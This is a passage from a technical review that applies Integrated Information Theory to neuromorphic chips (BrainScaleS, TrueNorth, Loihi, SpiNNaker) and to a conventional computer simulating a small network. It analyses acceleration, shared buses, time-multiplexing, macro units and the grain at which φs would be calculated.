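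In their 2026 assessment, Barrett and colleagues still conclude that the calculation is undefined for real systems such as brains. They consider a proposal by Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull to use entire future trajectories instead of single next states. They argue that this fails because calculating integration requires predicting one part of a system without knowledge of another, and specifying the unknown part's present state is not enough if its past also matters. They also point out that no one has worked out how to search all the grains of a realistic system. The 2026 framework resolves the first problem only if physics has the finest level it assumes, and it does not resolve the second, since its examples have at most eight units.

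These critics suggest alternatives that would treat speed differently. Barrett and colleagues propose calculating consciousness from the structure of the present state alone, perhaps the state of the brain's electromagnetic field. Such a theory would have no update grain, and a change of speed would matter only if it altered that structure. Barrett and Mediano also mention Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how quickly a system generates new information and, for many systems, has a definite value over all grains. Because it is a rate, it doubles when a system runs twice as fast. A measure of consciousness built directly on it could rise even when every part of a network speeds up equally, whereas φs would stay the same.

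## Accelerated analog chips: BrainScaleS

BrainScaleS is a family of neuromorphic chips from Heidelberg University. Their analog neuron circuits run roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than neurons in a brain. The chips come close to speeding up every part of a network, but spikes travel between neurons through digital circuits, some of which have fixed delays. IIT's developers have named BrainScaleS as a platform for studying artificial consciousness.

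### Circuits that follow a neuron's equations

A conventional simulation calculates a neuron's voltage step by step. The Heidelberg engineers, according to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), instead build a physical system that behaves as the equations describe. They use the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, which describes a neuron by its membrane voltage V and an adaptation current w:

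C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + gΔ exp[(V − V_T)/Δ] − w + I

τ dw/dt = a(V − V₀) − w

C is the membrane's capacitance, g is its leak conductance, V₀ is its resting voltage and I is the input from synapses. The exponential term produces the sudden rise of a spike once V passes V_T, and Δ sets how sharp the rise is. The adaptation current opposes the input. Its strength depends on a, and τ sets how quickly it builds up. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the circuit sends a spike, resets V and holds it there for a short refractory period.

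Without the exponential and adaptation terms, V returns to rest with a time constant of C/g. For illustration, a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 ms, while a circuit with 1 picofarad and 100 nanosiemens has one of 10 µs. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) attributes the thousandfold acceleration of the analog neurons, which run without a clock, to the capacitances and conductances natural to the chip technology.

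The first generation, BrainScaleS-1, has 384 chips and up to about 200,000 neurons on a silicon wafer 20 cm across. Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, give its nominal acceleration factor as 10,000, while *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) gives a typical range of 1,000 to 10,000. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses. Its default acceleration factor is 1,000. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) say in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* that users can adjust it within limits.

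Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, describe which parts of BrainScaleS-2 are analog and which are digital. A spike passes through both on its way from one neuron to another:

1. The analog voltage of the sending neuron crosses its threshold.
2. A digital control block aligns the spike with a clock that ticks every 8 nanoseconds (ns). It then puts the neuron's address on a bus, a set of wires that up to 64 neurons share.
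3. A digital router passes the address to rows of synapses. Each input line carries the spikes of up to 64 neurons in turn.
4. Each synapse compares the address with one in its own memory. If they match, it releases a current pulse of about 4 ns, whose height depends on the synapse's stored weight.
5. The pulse changes the voltage on the receiving neuron's analog input line. That voltage decays over microseconds, and the neuron's membrane responds about ten times more slowly still.

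Learning is also partly digital. Analog sensors in the synapses measure the time between incoming and outgoing spikes, and two processors on the chip read these measurements and update the weights.

Each modelled neuron needs at least one circuit of its own for the whole run, because the analog circuits run continuously and cannot take turns representing different neurons. They also cannot be paused. Vogginger and colleagues mention an experiment in which neurons on a wafer were still firing an hour after the initial stimulus. At an acceleration of 10,000, that hour corresponds to more than a year of model time, the time the same activity would take at ordinary speed.

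BrainScaleS-2 also has a non-spiking mode for conventional machine learning, in which engineers switch off the leak and the neurons only add up their inputs. In this mode the circuits can operate one after another.

### How uniform the speed-up is

The developers scale the time constants of membranes, synapses and adaptation together and speed up the inputs to match. On BrainScaleS-1, software compresses the timing of the input spikes 10,000-fold, and a memory beside the wafer replays them. In Vogginger and colleagues' example, 1.3 seconds of playback represents 3.5 hours of input. The network's surroundings therefore also run fast, unlike those of a fast network that receives input at ordinary speed.

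The digital links don't scale in the same way, because their delays depend on the hardware and not on the chosen acceleration.

| Process | Time on the hardware | Model time |
|---|---|---|
| Typical membrane time constant, BrainScaleS-2 | about 10 µs | about 10 ms |
| Clock step for spikes, BrainScaleS-2 | 8 ns | 0.008 ms |
| Spike from one chip to another, BrainScaleS-2 | 0.9–1.3 µs | 0.9–1.3 ms |
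| Input spike to a chip on the wafer, BrainScaleS-1 | 0.23 µs | 2.3 ms |
| The same input link when overloaded | 1.07 µs | 10.7 ms |

These are measurements or design values from the developers' papers, converted at accelerations of 1,000 and 10,000. Delays also vary from spike to spike. For delays between chips, Ilmberger and Schemmel measured variation of up to about 15% of the median. On BrainScaleS-1, an input link starts to lose spikes when the sources sharing it together send more than about 1,600 random spikes per second of model time.

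Changing the acceleration of a multi-chip system therefore changes the speed of its neurons but not of the links between chips. If users lower the acceleration from 1,000 to 500, membrane time constants double to about 20 µs, but a delay of 1.3 µs between chips stays the same and now represents 0.65 ms of model time instead of 1.3 ms. Ilmberger and Schemmel suggest slowing the neurons in this way if delays cause trouble. Signals in a brain also take time to travel, so a delay of a millisecond distorts the model only if the modelled network has a different delay.

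A newer design should shorten the delays. In *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) simulated direct links between neighbouring chips and found a delay of at least 16 ns per step, or 0.016 ms of model time. They have not yet built the design, and they expect the final router to add some delay.

The effect of speeding up a circuit on its thermal noise depends on how the designer does it. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and C is the capacitance. This is about 64 microvolts for 1 picofarad at room temperature. If the designer raises the circuit's conductance, the fluctuations stay the same size and become faster in proportion, as a uniform speed-up requires. If the designer lowers the capacitance instead, the fluctuations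 also grow, becoming ten times larger for a hundredfold reduction.

Much of the brain's randomness comes instead from its synapses, which, as Heinemann and Schemmel point out, transmit signals unreliably. A BrainScaleS synapse responds to nearly every spike that reaches it. The links in the new design make at most about one error in ten billion bits, which would damage roughly one 22-bit spike message in 450 million. Users making an accelerated copy of a noisy brain network would have to add much more randomness than this.

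Manufacturing also leaves small, permanent differences between circuits that should be identical. Engineers calibrate each circuit to reduce this mismatch. After calibration, all 128 neurons tested for *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (2022) reproduced a range of target firing patterns, with slight differences in the number and timing of spikes. *Accelerated physical emulation of Bayesian inference in spiking neural networks* (2018) reports that considerable diversity remained on the older wafer. Mismatch changes the transition probabilities, and so presumably φs, but it does not make a circuit less predictable. It also makes exact ties between symmetrical groups of neurons unlikely.

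At the level of spikes, a single BrainScaleS-2 chip with fixed weights is close to a uniform speed-up of the network it models. Several connected chips are a partial speed-up, though they differ only slightly from a uniform one as long as the links between them are not overloaded. Neither is a fast copy of brain tissue, because the circuits are made of different smaller parts than neurons are. The argument that a uniform speed-up makes no difference to φs applies only to a copy that matches the original down to its micro units.

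### Applying the theory to the chip

To decide whether a BrainScaleS chip is conscious according to IIT, we would first need to identify its micro units, then its macro units, its complexes and their grain. The hardware papers provide only part of the information needed for each step.

| Question | Known | Inferred from IIT's definitions | Uncomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the micro units? | Analog parts have continuously varying voltages and currents | They must be finer than transistors | The finest units and their TPM |
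| Is a neuron circuit a macro unit? | V and w affect each other | Possibly, without its synapses | φs of the circuit and of its parts |
| Do the neurons form one complex? | They share buses | Probably not | φs of any group of neurons |
| What is the intrinsic grain? | Membranes respond in about 10 µs | About 30 µs, if the neurons do form a complex | The grain where φs peaks |

A transistor in a digital circuit can be treated as a switch with two states, but the transistors in an analog neuron pass a continuously varying current, so they cannot serve as two-state micro units. The micro units would have to be finer, perhaps sites that either hold an electron or don't. A 1-picofarad capacitor charged to 1 volt stores the charge of about six million electrons, so even one neuron circuit might contain millions of micro units, too many for anyone to search all the ways of grouping them.

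A neuron circuit could still qualify as a macro unit that is ON when it has recently sent a spike. Its voltage and adaptation current influence each other, so its parts may be integrated. The synapses are less likely to belong to the same unit because, while the weights are fixed, a synapse influences its neuron but the neuron doesn't influence the synapse. The neuron does signal the timing sensors in its synapses, but this can change the weights only through a processor. A group's φs is zero if some of its parts influence the rest without being influenced in return, so the synapses would probably be background.

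The theory's units may also differ from the ones the user has in mind. Engineers can join several neuron circuits to model one neuron with branches. Under IIT, the joined circuits might count as one unit or several, depending on their φs.

Whether the units form one large complex depends partly on the network a user loads. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, explain that a network whose signals run only forwards, from layer to layer, has no integrated information as a whole. The neurons of such a network cannot form one complex on BrainScaleS, however fast they run. If the network has recurrent connections, whether they form one depends on how the chip carries their spikes.

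### Shared wires as a possible bottleneck

The shared buses are a problem for IIT's current method. A background unit can serve only one macro unit, so if 64 neurons share a bus and the bus is treated as background, only one of them keeps its influence through it. The bus can't be a part of all 64 neurons either, because macro units may not share constituents.

One could instead count the bus itself as a unit of the complex. Nearly all influence between neurons would then pass through a few bus units, and such bottlenecks tend to lower φs. Albantakis and colleagues' six-unit network with a bottleneck broke up into five small complexes. By analogy, a BrainScaleS chip might contain hundreds of small complexes, each made up of one neuron circuit or a few joined directly by analog wires. This is an inference from the published rules, and calculating the actual values could prove it wrong.

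Engineers can usually ignore the fact that neurons share a bus. If 64 neurons each fire ten times per second of model time, their bus carries 640,000 spikes per second of real time. Each spike takes 8 ns, so the bus is busy only about 0.5% of the time and spikes rarely have to wait. But IIT gives rare states the same weight as common ones, including the state in which all 64 neurons fire together and the last spike waits about half a microsecond. When neurons fire together, two that have no connection in the model can affect the timing of each other's spikes.

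Larger BrainScaleS systems share even more. In Ilmberger and Schemmel's system, every spike from one chip to another passes through a central digital unit. They expect to connect at least 120 chips, with about 61,000 neurons, by adding a second layer of such units. Heinemann and Schemmel would replace the central unit with a grid of links between neighbours, but each link would still carry one spike message at a time. Each message has a 19-bit address, enough to label 524,288 neurons. Engineers use shared links because neurons fire rarely compared with the speed of digital circuits, and separate wires for every connection would take up far too much room.

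Whether sharing should matter so much is debatable, because a fast bus that almost never delays a spike has nearly the same effect on the neurons as private wires. A defender of IIT could accept the difference, since the theory is about causal structure and not behaviour, or revise the rules to let a wire serve different neurons at different moments within one macro update.

### The grain in microseconds, and the need for alternatives

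If the neurons formed a complex and their grain scaled with their time constants, the 30 ms grain expected for the brain would become 30 µs on BrainScaleS-2 and 3 µs on BrainScaleS-1. A grain of 30 µs is three times the typical membrane time constant and spans 3,750 of the 8 ns clock steps. These estimates fit Comolatti and colleagues' expectation that the grain follows the speed of synapses and cells, but they are no better supported than the estimate for the brain.

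The delay between BrainScaleS-2 chips is only 3–4% of such a grain. The delay on an overloaded BrainScaleS-1 input link would be about a third of a 3 µs grain, long enough to move many spikes into a different window. If the complexes were small groups of digital gates instead, their grains might last only nanoseconds, and their length would not depend on how much the analog neurons are accelerated.

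Under Mayner and colleagues' revised formula, the neurons would also need alternatives. Even an analog neuron with little noise could have some, because its macro state doesn't specify its exact voltage. Suppose steady input raises the voltage at a constant rate from reset to threshold in 100 µs, and the calculation gives every voltage equal weight. The chance of a spike in the next 30 µs is then 0.3, even if the circuit contains no noise. Silence, the likelier outcome, has a probability of 0.7, which gives a differentiation of −log₂(0.7), or about 0.51 ibits. The neuron might therefore have enough alternatives at a grain of 30 µs, although it has almost none at 8 ns.

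Random input may help less than it appears to. The chips have generators that feed background spikes to the neurons, and on BrainScaleS-1 the irregular spike trains are pseudo-random, meaning they look random but follow fixed digital rules. The effect calculation treats a generator as part of the background and fixes it in its actual state. That state determines the coming spikes, so, unlike physical noise, they add no alternatives of their own.

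### What IIT's authors expect

Tononi and Koch argued in 2014 that, under IIT, a computer running a detailed brain simulation would probably break up into many small complexes. In a note to the same paper, they added that they saw no reason why a neuromorphic model of the human brain could not one day approximate our level of consciousness, if its hardware were brain-like and it did not rely on software running on a digital computer.

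In *What we are is more than what we do*, Albantakis and Tononi (2021) state a stricter condition, that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if it satisfied all of IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. Neither paper makes consciousness depend on running at biological speed. BrainScaleS only partly meets the 2014 condition because its neurons are physical circuits but its spikes travel through digital routers.

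In their 2025 proposal for research on artificial consciousness, Marshall and colleagues name BrainScaleS as a practical platform. They plan to model a neuromorphic computer and program it to reproduce the behaviour of a small target system. They would then look for complexes at every grain in both systems and compare their cause–effect structures. They would count two structures as the same if relabelling the units of one turned it into the other.

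One advantage of an artificial system over a brain is that researchers can derive its TPM from its design. The remaining obstacle is the number of states, cuts and groupings to search. Marshall and colleagues propose to examine only the most promising ones, or to take random samples and report φs with a margin of error. They would check both methods on networks small enough to calculate φs exactly. They also plan to put controlled randomness into both systems, because IIT requires alternatives.

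They list three possible outcomes. The examples in the right-hand column are inferences about how each might arise on BrainScaleS.

| Outcome for the neuromorphic system | How it might arise |
|---|---|
| Little causal structure of its own | The shared buses separate the neurons into small complexes |
| A rich structure unrelated to the modelled function | The intrinsic units are groups of circuits that do not correspond to the target's units |
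| A rich structure that matches the target's | Each modelled unit corresponds to one macro unit, and their connections survive the calculation |

The proposal contains no calculated φs for any neuromorphic system. It contrasts conventional computers, whose bottlenecks break them into small complexes, with neuromorphic designs, which it describes as lacking such bottlenecks. That is true of the networks users design, but BrainScaleS carries their connections over shared buses, so the result could depend on how much detail the researchers include. A model that gives each neuron one unit and private connections leaves out the buses, which makes a match with the target more likely from the start. A test of the real chip would have to include the routers and the parts inside each neuron.

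### Why resemblance is not enough

In the 2023 preprint *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, neuroscientists Benitez, Pennartz and Senn argue that the differences between biological and artificial brains are not fundamental and are "vanishing" as neuromorphic designs improve. They acknowledge that current chips are not fully analog, but note that a growing share of the components is, and consider fully analog chips attainable.

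Benitez and colleagues support this view with a thought experiment. Doctors implant neuromorphic chips in patients to restore lost functions, first movement and later perception and feeling. The chips learn alongside the patients' own neurons. Engineers eventually assemble chips trained in many patients into a complete artificial brain. Benitez and colleagues see no reason why the whole could not be conscious if every part could contribute to a patient's conscious experience.

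IIT's proponents could accept that conclusion for some artificial brains, but not on this argument alone. A chip might send the right signals to a patient's neurons while remaining outside the patient's complex. It would then influence the experience without being part of its substrate. A brain built from such chips could behave like the patients' brains and still break up into small complexes.

Benitez and colleagues agree that behaviour is not enough, and propose an extended Turing test that also compares a machine's internal circuits with those of a human brain, including a map of the connections between neurons. IIT would require a finer comparison. Two chips could have the same map and produce nearly identical spikes even if one has a private wire for every connection and the other sends spikes over a shared bus. By IIT's current rules, the first might be one large complex and the second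 hundreds of small ones.

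## Clocked neuromorphic chips: TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker

TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker are digital systems that run models of spiking neurons. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reviews all three as brain-inspired hardware. All three systems advance the modelled network in time steps, and in each a single circuit updates many modelled neurons in turn (time-multiplexing). In IIT, only the causal structure of the physical circuits matters. A chip can run a brain-like network and still be built much like an ordinary computer, so the label "neuromorphic" does not determine what IIT implies about it.

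No one has calculated φs for any of these systems. The conclusions below about their units and grains are inferences from Marshall and colleagues' rules.

### How each system advances time

IBM's TrueNorth, presented in 2014, has 4,096 cores with 256 modelled neurons each, or about a million in all. Its time step is called a tick. Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, give the rule that each neuron follows:

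V(t + 1) = V(t) + Σ xᵢ(t)wᵢ + L

V is the neuron's potential, and L is a constant leak. Each xᵢ is 1 if input i has just received a spike and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that input. If V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and resets. The chip typically runs at 1,000 ticks per second, but it can run faster.

Descriptions of TrueNorth differ on whether it has a clock. Modha (2014), who led the project, wrote in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that it has none, while *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) describes a 1 kHz global clock. Both can be right because, as Carney (2017) explains, an external signal marks each tick and prompts every core to start processing its spikes, but part of the chip's logic responds to events without waiting for a clock.

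Intel's Loihi, introduced in 2017, has 128 cores that each update up to 1,024 neurons. The length of its time step varies, because the cores begin a new step only after exchanging messages to confirm that they have all finished the last one. A step takes longer when the network is more active.

SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, runs software on ordinary processor cores. A timer, usually set to one millisecond, makes each core update its neurons one by one. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) describes the full machine as a massively parallel digital computer with 65,536 chips of 18 cores each. At about 1,000 neurons per core, it can simulate roughly a billion neurons.

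| System | What starts a new step | Modelled neurons per core |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | An external tick, usually every 1 ms | 256 |
| Loihi | Messages that all cores have finished | up to 1,024 |
| SpiNNaker | A timer, usually every 1 ms | about 1,000 |

The newer generations still do not give each neuron its own circuit. Loihi 2, from 2021, holds up to 8,192 neurons per core and lets users program the neuron's equation. SpiNNaker2 has 152 processor cores on each chip and still runs neuron models mainly in software. IBM's NorthPole, which Modha (2025) lists after TrueNorth in *EE Times Interview by Sunny Bains*, runs conventional deep networks instead of spiking neurons.

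### One circuit and 256 neurons

The circuit that updates neurons in a TrueNorth core takes turns among up to 256 of them, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). The engineers chose this arrangement to save space and power. For *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020), researchers reproduced such a core in reprogrammable hardware, which makes the order of events clear:

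1. The core loads the first neuron's potential and its four possible synaptic weights into the neuron circuit.
2. The circuit goes through the core's 256 input lines. If a line carries a spike and has a synapse onto this neuron, the circuit adds the corresponding weight to the potential.
3. The circuit compares the total with the threshold, and sends a spike and resets the potential if the total is high enough.
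4. The core saves the new potential and loads the next neuron.

A full round takes 256 × 256, or 65,536, checks. To finish within a 1 ms tick, the circuit must make each check in about 15 nanoseconds (ns).

Each modelled neuron does have some matter of its own, which is its share of the core's memory. The memory holds 12.75 kilobytes, or about 400 bits per neuron. Of those bits, 256 record which input lines have a synapse onto the neuron, and the rest hold its potential, its settings and the destination of its spikes.

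*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* instead describes each core as having 256 neuron circuits. The difference hardly matters to someone programming the chip, because 256 slow circuits and one fast circuit can produce the same spikes on every tick, but under IIT the two designs could have very different complexes.

### Connections in the model and on the chip

Suppose the modelled network has a connection from neuron 5 to neuron 9 in the same core. No wire runs between their memory cells. When neuron 5 spikes, the neuron circuit passes the spike to a router, which delivers it to one of the core's input lines. On a later tick, when the same circuit updates neuron 9, it detects the spike on that line, reads the bit that records the synapse, and adds the weight to neuron 9's potential.

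Deleting this connection from the model changes one bit in the memory but none of the wires. The wires from the memory to the neuron circuit exist for all 256 neurons, whatever network the user loads.

The model's neurons do not always match the chip's one to one, either. A TrueNorth neuron can send its spikes to only one input line on one core. Esser and colleagues explain that if a modelled neuron has targets on several cores, users must set up several copies that behave identically. Their networks also used a pair of copies for each feature, one to deliver positive weights and the other negative. One neuron in the model can thus correspond to several rows of memory on the chip. *A Digital Neuromorphic Architecture Efficiently Facilitating Complex Synaptic Response Functions* (2017) also finds no obvious way to reproduce on TrueNorth several connections with different delays between the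 same two neurons.

IBM developed TrueNorth alongside Compass, a software simulator that let engineers write and test programs before they had a chip. Modha reports that the two matched spike for spike, so a recording of the spikes would look the same whether they came from the chip or the simulator.

### Candidate macro units in a shared core

For a modelled neuron to be one of IIT's units, it would have to correspond to a macro unit made from the core's physical parts. Suppose that the finest units are logic gates and memory cells, each with two states. This is a simplification, because both consist of transistors. There are several ways to try to build 256 macro units from one core:

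| Candidate for each neuron | Does it share constituents? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its row of memory cells | No | The cells do not affect one another directly |
| Its row and the neuron circuit | Yes | Only one neuron can have the circuit |
| Its row, with the circuit as background | No | The circuit can serve only one neuron |
| Its row, with the circuit as a separate unit | No | The rows still fail as units, and all influence passes through the circuit |

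The first candidate, a row of memory cells, meets the rule against shared constituents but not the requirement that a macro unit have a higher φs than any system within it. The cells have no direct influence on one another, so the row has a φs of 0. A single cell that holds its bit almost perfectly has a φs of nearly 1 ibit by the older formula. Mayner and colleagues' revised formula reduces the cell's φs to almost zero, but this is still higher than the row's, which remains exactly zero.

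Adding the neuron circuit lets the cells affect one another, because the circuit reads the old potential and writes a new one that depends on every bit of the old one. A row and the circuit might therefore form an integrated loop. But each core has only one circuit for its 256 rows, so even if the loop passes every other test, at most one neuron per core could form a unit this way, or 4,096 of the million on the chip.

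Under the current rules, the circuit cannot belong to neuron 1 during the first part of the tick, to neuron 2 during the next part, and so on, although engineers think about the chip this way. Marshall and colleagues require a macro unit's constituents to stay fixed throughout its update. The mapping from micro states to ON and OFF may depend on the circuit's state only while the circuit is working for a particular neuron, but the circuit still counts as that unit's constituent for the whole period, so no other unit may include it.

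Treating the circuit as background does not help, because if the circuit is serving neuron 1, it receives noise instead of the potentials of the other 255 neurons. The calculation then gives those neurons no influence on their own future or on one another.

The tick signal also reaches every part of the core, but it causes no such problem. Its source receives no signals from the neurons, so it does not carry one neuron's influence to another. An analyst can assign the source to any one macro unit, and it will still send ticks to all of them.

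One could also treat a whole core as one macro unit. This avoids sharing within the core, but the unit would have only two states instead of the vast number of joint states of 256 neurons. The chip would then have at most 4,096 units, in a grid of 64 by 64. A spike to a distant core passes through the routers of the cores in between, and IIT's method blocks influence that travels through another unit's constituents. So each core would keep its direct influence only on its immediate neighbours. Nobody has shown that a core would qualify as a unit.

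These results depend on rules that IIT's proponents could revise. A critic could argue that a circuit serving 256 neurons at 256 different times is not counted twice, so the reason for the rule against sharing does not apply. A defender could answer that these neurons have no simultaneous causal power, because only one of them at a time can affect anything outside its own memory.

### What a change of tick rate does

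Lowering the tick rate of a chip like TrueNorth slows it only partly, because its gates respond as quickly as before and only the signal to start the next round comes later.

Suppose a micro update lasts 1 ns and each of a core's 65,536 checks takes 5 ns, so a round takes about 0.33 ms.

| Tick rate | Micro updates per tick | Spent working | Spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kHz | 500,000 | about 330,000 | about 170,000 |
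| 1 kHz | 1 million | about 330,000 | about 670,000 |
| 1 Hz | 1 billion | about 330,000 | nearly 1 billion |

Slowing the tick from 1 kHz to 1 Hz leaves the work in each tick unchanged but makes the wait after it about 1,500 times longer. The share of time the core spends working falls from a third to 0.03%. This core could not run faster than about 3,000 ticks per second, because a new tick would arrive before the previous round had ended.

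Users do change the tick rate in practice. Esser and colleagues classified one image or sound sample per tick and reached between 1,200 and 2,600 classifications per second, so their chips ticked faster than the usual 1,000 times per second. At 2,600 ticks per second, a network completes 30 ticks in about 12 ms instead of 30 ms. This is a uniform 2.6-fold speed-up of the modelled network, but the main change in the physical chip is that the circuits spend less time idle.

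The effect of tick rate on IIT's candidate systems depends on their grain. A small group of gates that affect one another within a few nanoseconds has practically the same φs in a given state at any tick rate. With a slower tick, the group changes state less often and spends more of each hour in the state it holds between ticks.

Another possible system contains both a row of memory and the neuron circuit, with the core's controller as background. While the controller waits for the next tick, the circuit does not read the row, so the two do not influence each other. The system's φs is then zero at every grain too short to reach the next tick. In this example, such a system could exist at a grain of a few microseconds for at most about a third of the time at 1 kHz and 0.03% of the time at 1 Hz.

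A macro unit whose grain is a whole tick could include the wait within its update. Its grain would be a million micro updates at 1 kHz and a billion at 1 Hz. But its constituents must still have a higher φs than every other system made from the same parts at an equal or finer grain. Slowing the clock from 1 kHz to 1 Hz leaves the φs of the fast competing systems practically unchanged, and extends the range of competing grains from a million micro updates to a billion. A slower tick can therefore disqualify a macro unit by adding competitors, and is unlikely to help one whose constituents already have a lower φs than a small group of fast gates.

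Under the revised formula, a longer wait helps slightly because it allows more time for errors and so provides more alternatives. Suppose a memory cell flips by accident once in 10¹⁵ micro updates. Its differentiation over one tick is about 1.4 billionths of an ibit at 1 kHz and 1.4 millionths at 1 Hz. By the single-unit formula, its φs would be highest at a grain of about four days. This could apply to the bits that record TrueNorth's synapses, because the chip has no learning mechanism and does not rewrite them as it runs. Their best grain would not depend on the tick or on the neurons that the chip models.

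Loihi's steps vary in length, whereas a macro unit's grain is a fixed number of micro updates. If one step takes 5,000 ns and the next 8,000 ns, a window of 5,000 1 ns updates covers the first step but only part of the second. A macro unit therefore could not have "one step" as its grain, although its mapping might detect the end of a step from the chip's state. Because Loihi does not wait for a fixed tick, engineers can make it run faster by speeding up its circuits, for example with a higher supply voltage. This would be closer to a uniform speed-up than a change in TrueNorth's tick rate would be.

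On SpiNNaker, engineers could change the processors' clock or the timer. A slower timer mainly makes the processors wait longer, as on TrueNorth. A slower processor clock makes each instruction take longer, but it does not slow the memory chips or the links between processors to the same extent, so it too slows the system only partially.

### Ranking the designs

The three systems differ in how closely their wiring follows the network they model.

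| Rank | System | The neuron's rule | A modelled connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrueNorth | A dedicated circuit with adjustable settings | One bit in a grid of 256 by 256, and a route between cores |
| 2 | Loihi | A dedicated circuit; programmable in Loihi 2 | Entries in the core's memory, and a route between cores |
| 3 | SpiNNaker | Instructions that a general processor follows | Data that a processor fetches from memory |

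TrueNorth ranks first because it shares each circuit among the fewest neurons and stores each core's synapses in a grid laid out like the connections. Its lead over Loihi is small because TrueNorth's networks need extra copies of neurons. SpiNNaker ranks last because even the neuron's rule is software. *A Digital Neuromorphic Architecture Efficiently Facilitating Complex Synaptic Response Functions* notes that SpiNNaker's processors can run arbitrary neuron models, so nothing in their wiring is specific to any of them. BrainScaleS would rank above all three because each of its modelled neurons has at least one analog circuit of its own.

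Marshall and colleagues suggest that neuromorphic hardware may favour a large complex. Their suggestion fits BrainScaleS better than TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker, which are digital and have a shared circuit between any two neurons in a core. Under IIT's current rules, these three systems would probably break up into many small complexes that do not correspond to the modelled neurons.

The ranking is an inference from the designs, not a ranking of φs, which no one can calculate exactly for chips of this size. TrueNorth has 5.4 billion transistors, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*. A chip that closely resembles the network it models also doesn't necessarily have a high φs. A SpiNNaker processor could contain a small complex with a higher φs than any on TrueNorth, even though its wiring is less like a brain's.

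## A conventional computer that simulates a network

An ordinary computer resembles the network it simulates even less than SpiNNaker does, because a few processor cores do the work of every modelled unit. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), from Tononi's group, analyses a very small computer of this kind. It compares pairs of systems made of ON/OFF units, in which one system is a stored-program computer that reproduces the other's behaviour exactly, and concludes that, under IIT, two systems can do the same thing without having the same experience.

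### A four-unit target and its simulator

The first target consists of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. The computer that simulates it has 117 units. Marshall and colleagues explain how it works:

1. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state.
2. Program and instruction registers hold the target's transition table.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the simulated state with the table to find the next state.
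4. Buffer units hold the next state until the clock allows the data registers to take it over.

The clock uses frequency dividers, circuits that turn a fast tick into a slower one. The computer needs eight updates to simulate each step of the target, and the simulated state stays the same in between. Apart from this delay, the two systems go through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

The program can be very short. A deterministic system of four units has 16 possible states, and recording which state comes next takes four bits for each state, so 64 bits describe the target system completely. With other values for those bits, the same kind of computer could simulate any of the 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) deterministic four-unit systems without any change to its wiring.

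At the finest grain, the results were as follows.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| φs of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | one, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | high for its size | at most 6 in each complex |

Complexes cannot overlap, so the 24 average fewer than five units each. The computer broke up this way whatever state it was in.

In a computer like this, the clock affects the data registers but the registers don't affect the clock. Such one-way influence is at least one reason that φs is zero for the whole computer, and it is enough to make it zero.

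The researchers then changed the target to four new units, W, X, Y and Z, which follow Rule 110. Under this rule, a unit turns OFF if it and both its neighbours are in the same state, or if only its left neighbour is ON. Otherwise it turns ON. The new target's cause–effect structure is very different from the first one's, but the structures in the computer stayed simple and much the same. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the computer's structures as generally trivial and largely unaffected by what it simulates.

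According to IIT, parts of the computer can be conscious even though the whole has a φs of zero. *AI and Consciousness* describes IIT as potentially very liberal about machines, because it implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. Tononi and Koch wrote that digital computers would experience "next to nothing". Both descriptions fit the 24 complexes, which are small groups of gates that would each have a minimal experience. These experiences would have almost nothing to do with the program.

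The published values come from the older formula for φs. Under the revised formula of Mayner and colleagues, the contrast would disappear at this grain, because both systems are deterministic and neither would contain a complex.

### Why eight updates do not count as one

Every eight updates, the registers P′ to S′ take on the states that P to S would reach in one update. An observer who treated eight updates as a single step and the four registers as four units, and recorded only these registers once per step, would obtain exactly the target's transition table.

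The earlier network of XOR gates and relays had a higher value over two updates than over one, and a grain of eight updates could in principle also give a higher value, so the length of the step is not the obstacle.

The difficulty is in grouping the computer's parts into macro units. A data register only stores a bit. The multiplexer, the program and the buffers turn the present state of P′ into the next state of Q′, and they serve all four registers. Under IIT's rules, two macro units can't share these parts, so if one macro unit included them, the other three would have no mechanism. The same problem arises for the neurons in a TrueNorth core.

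Adding more parts to a unit can also disqualify it. A group that contains a register, the multiplexer and the clock has a φs of zero, again because of the clock, while small groups of gates inside it have a higher φs. Albantakis and colleagues require a unit to be more integrated than any smaller group inside it because otherwise, they say, one could "make something out of nothing", building an integrated whole from parts that are not themselves integrated.

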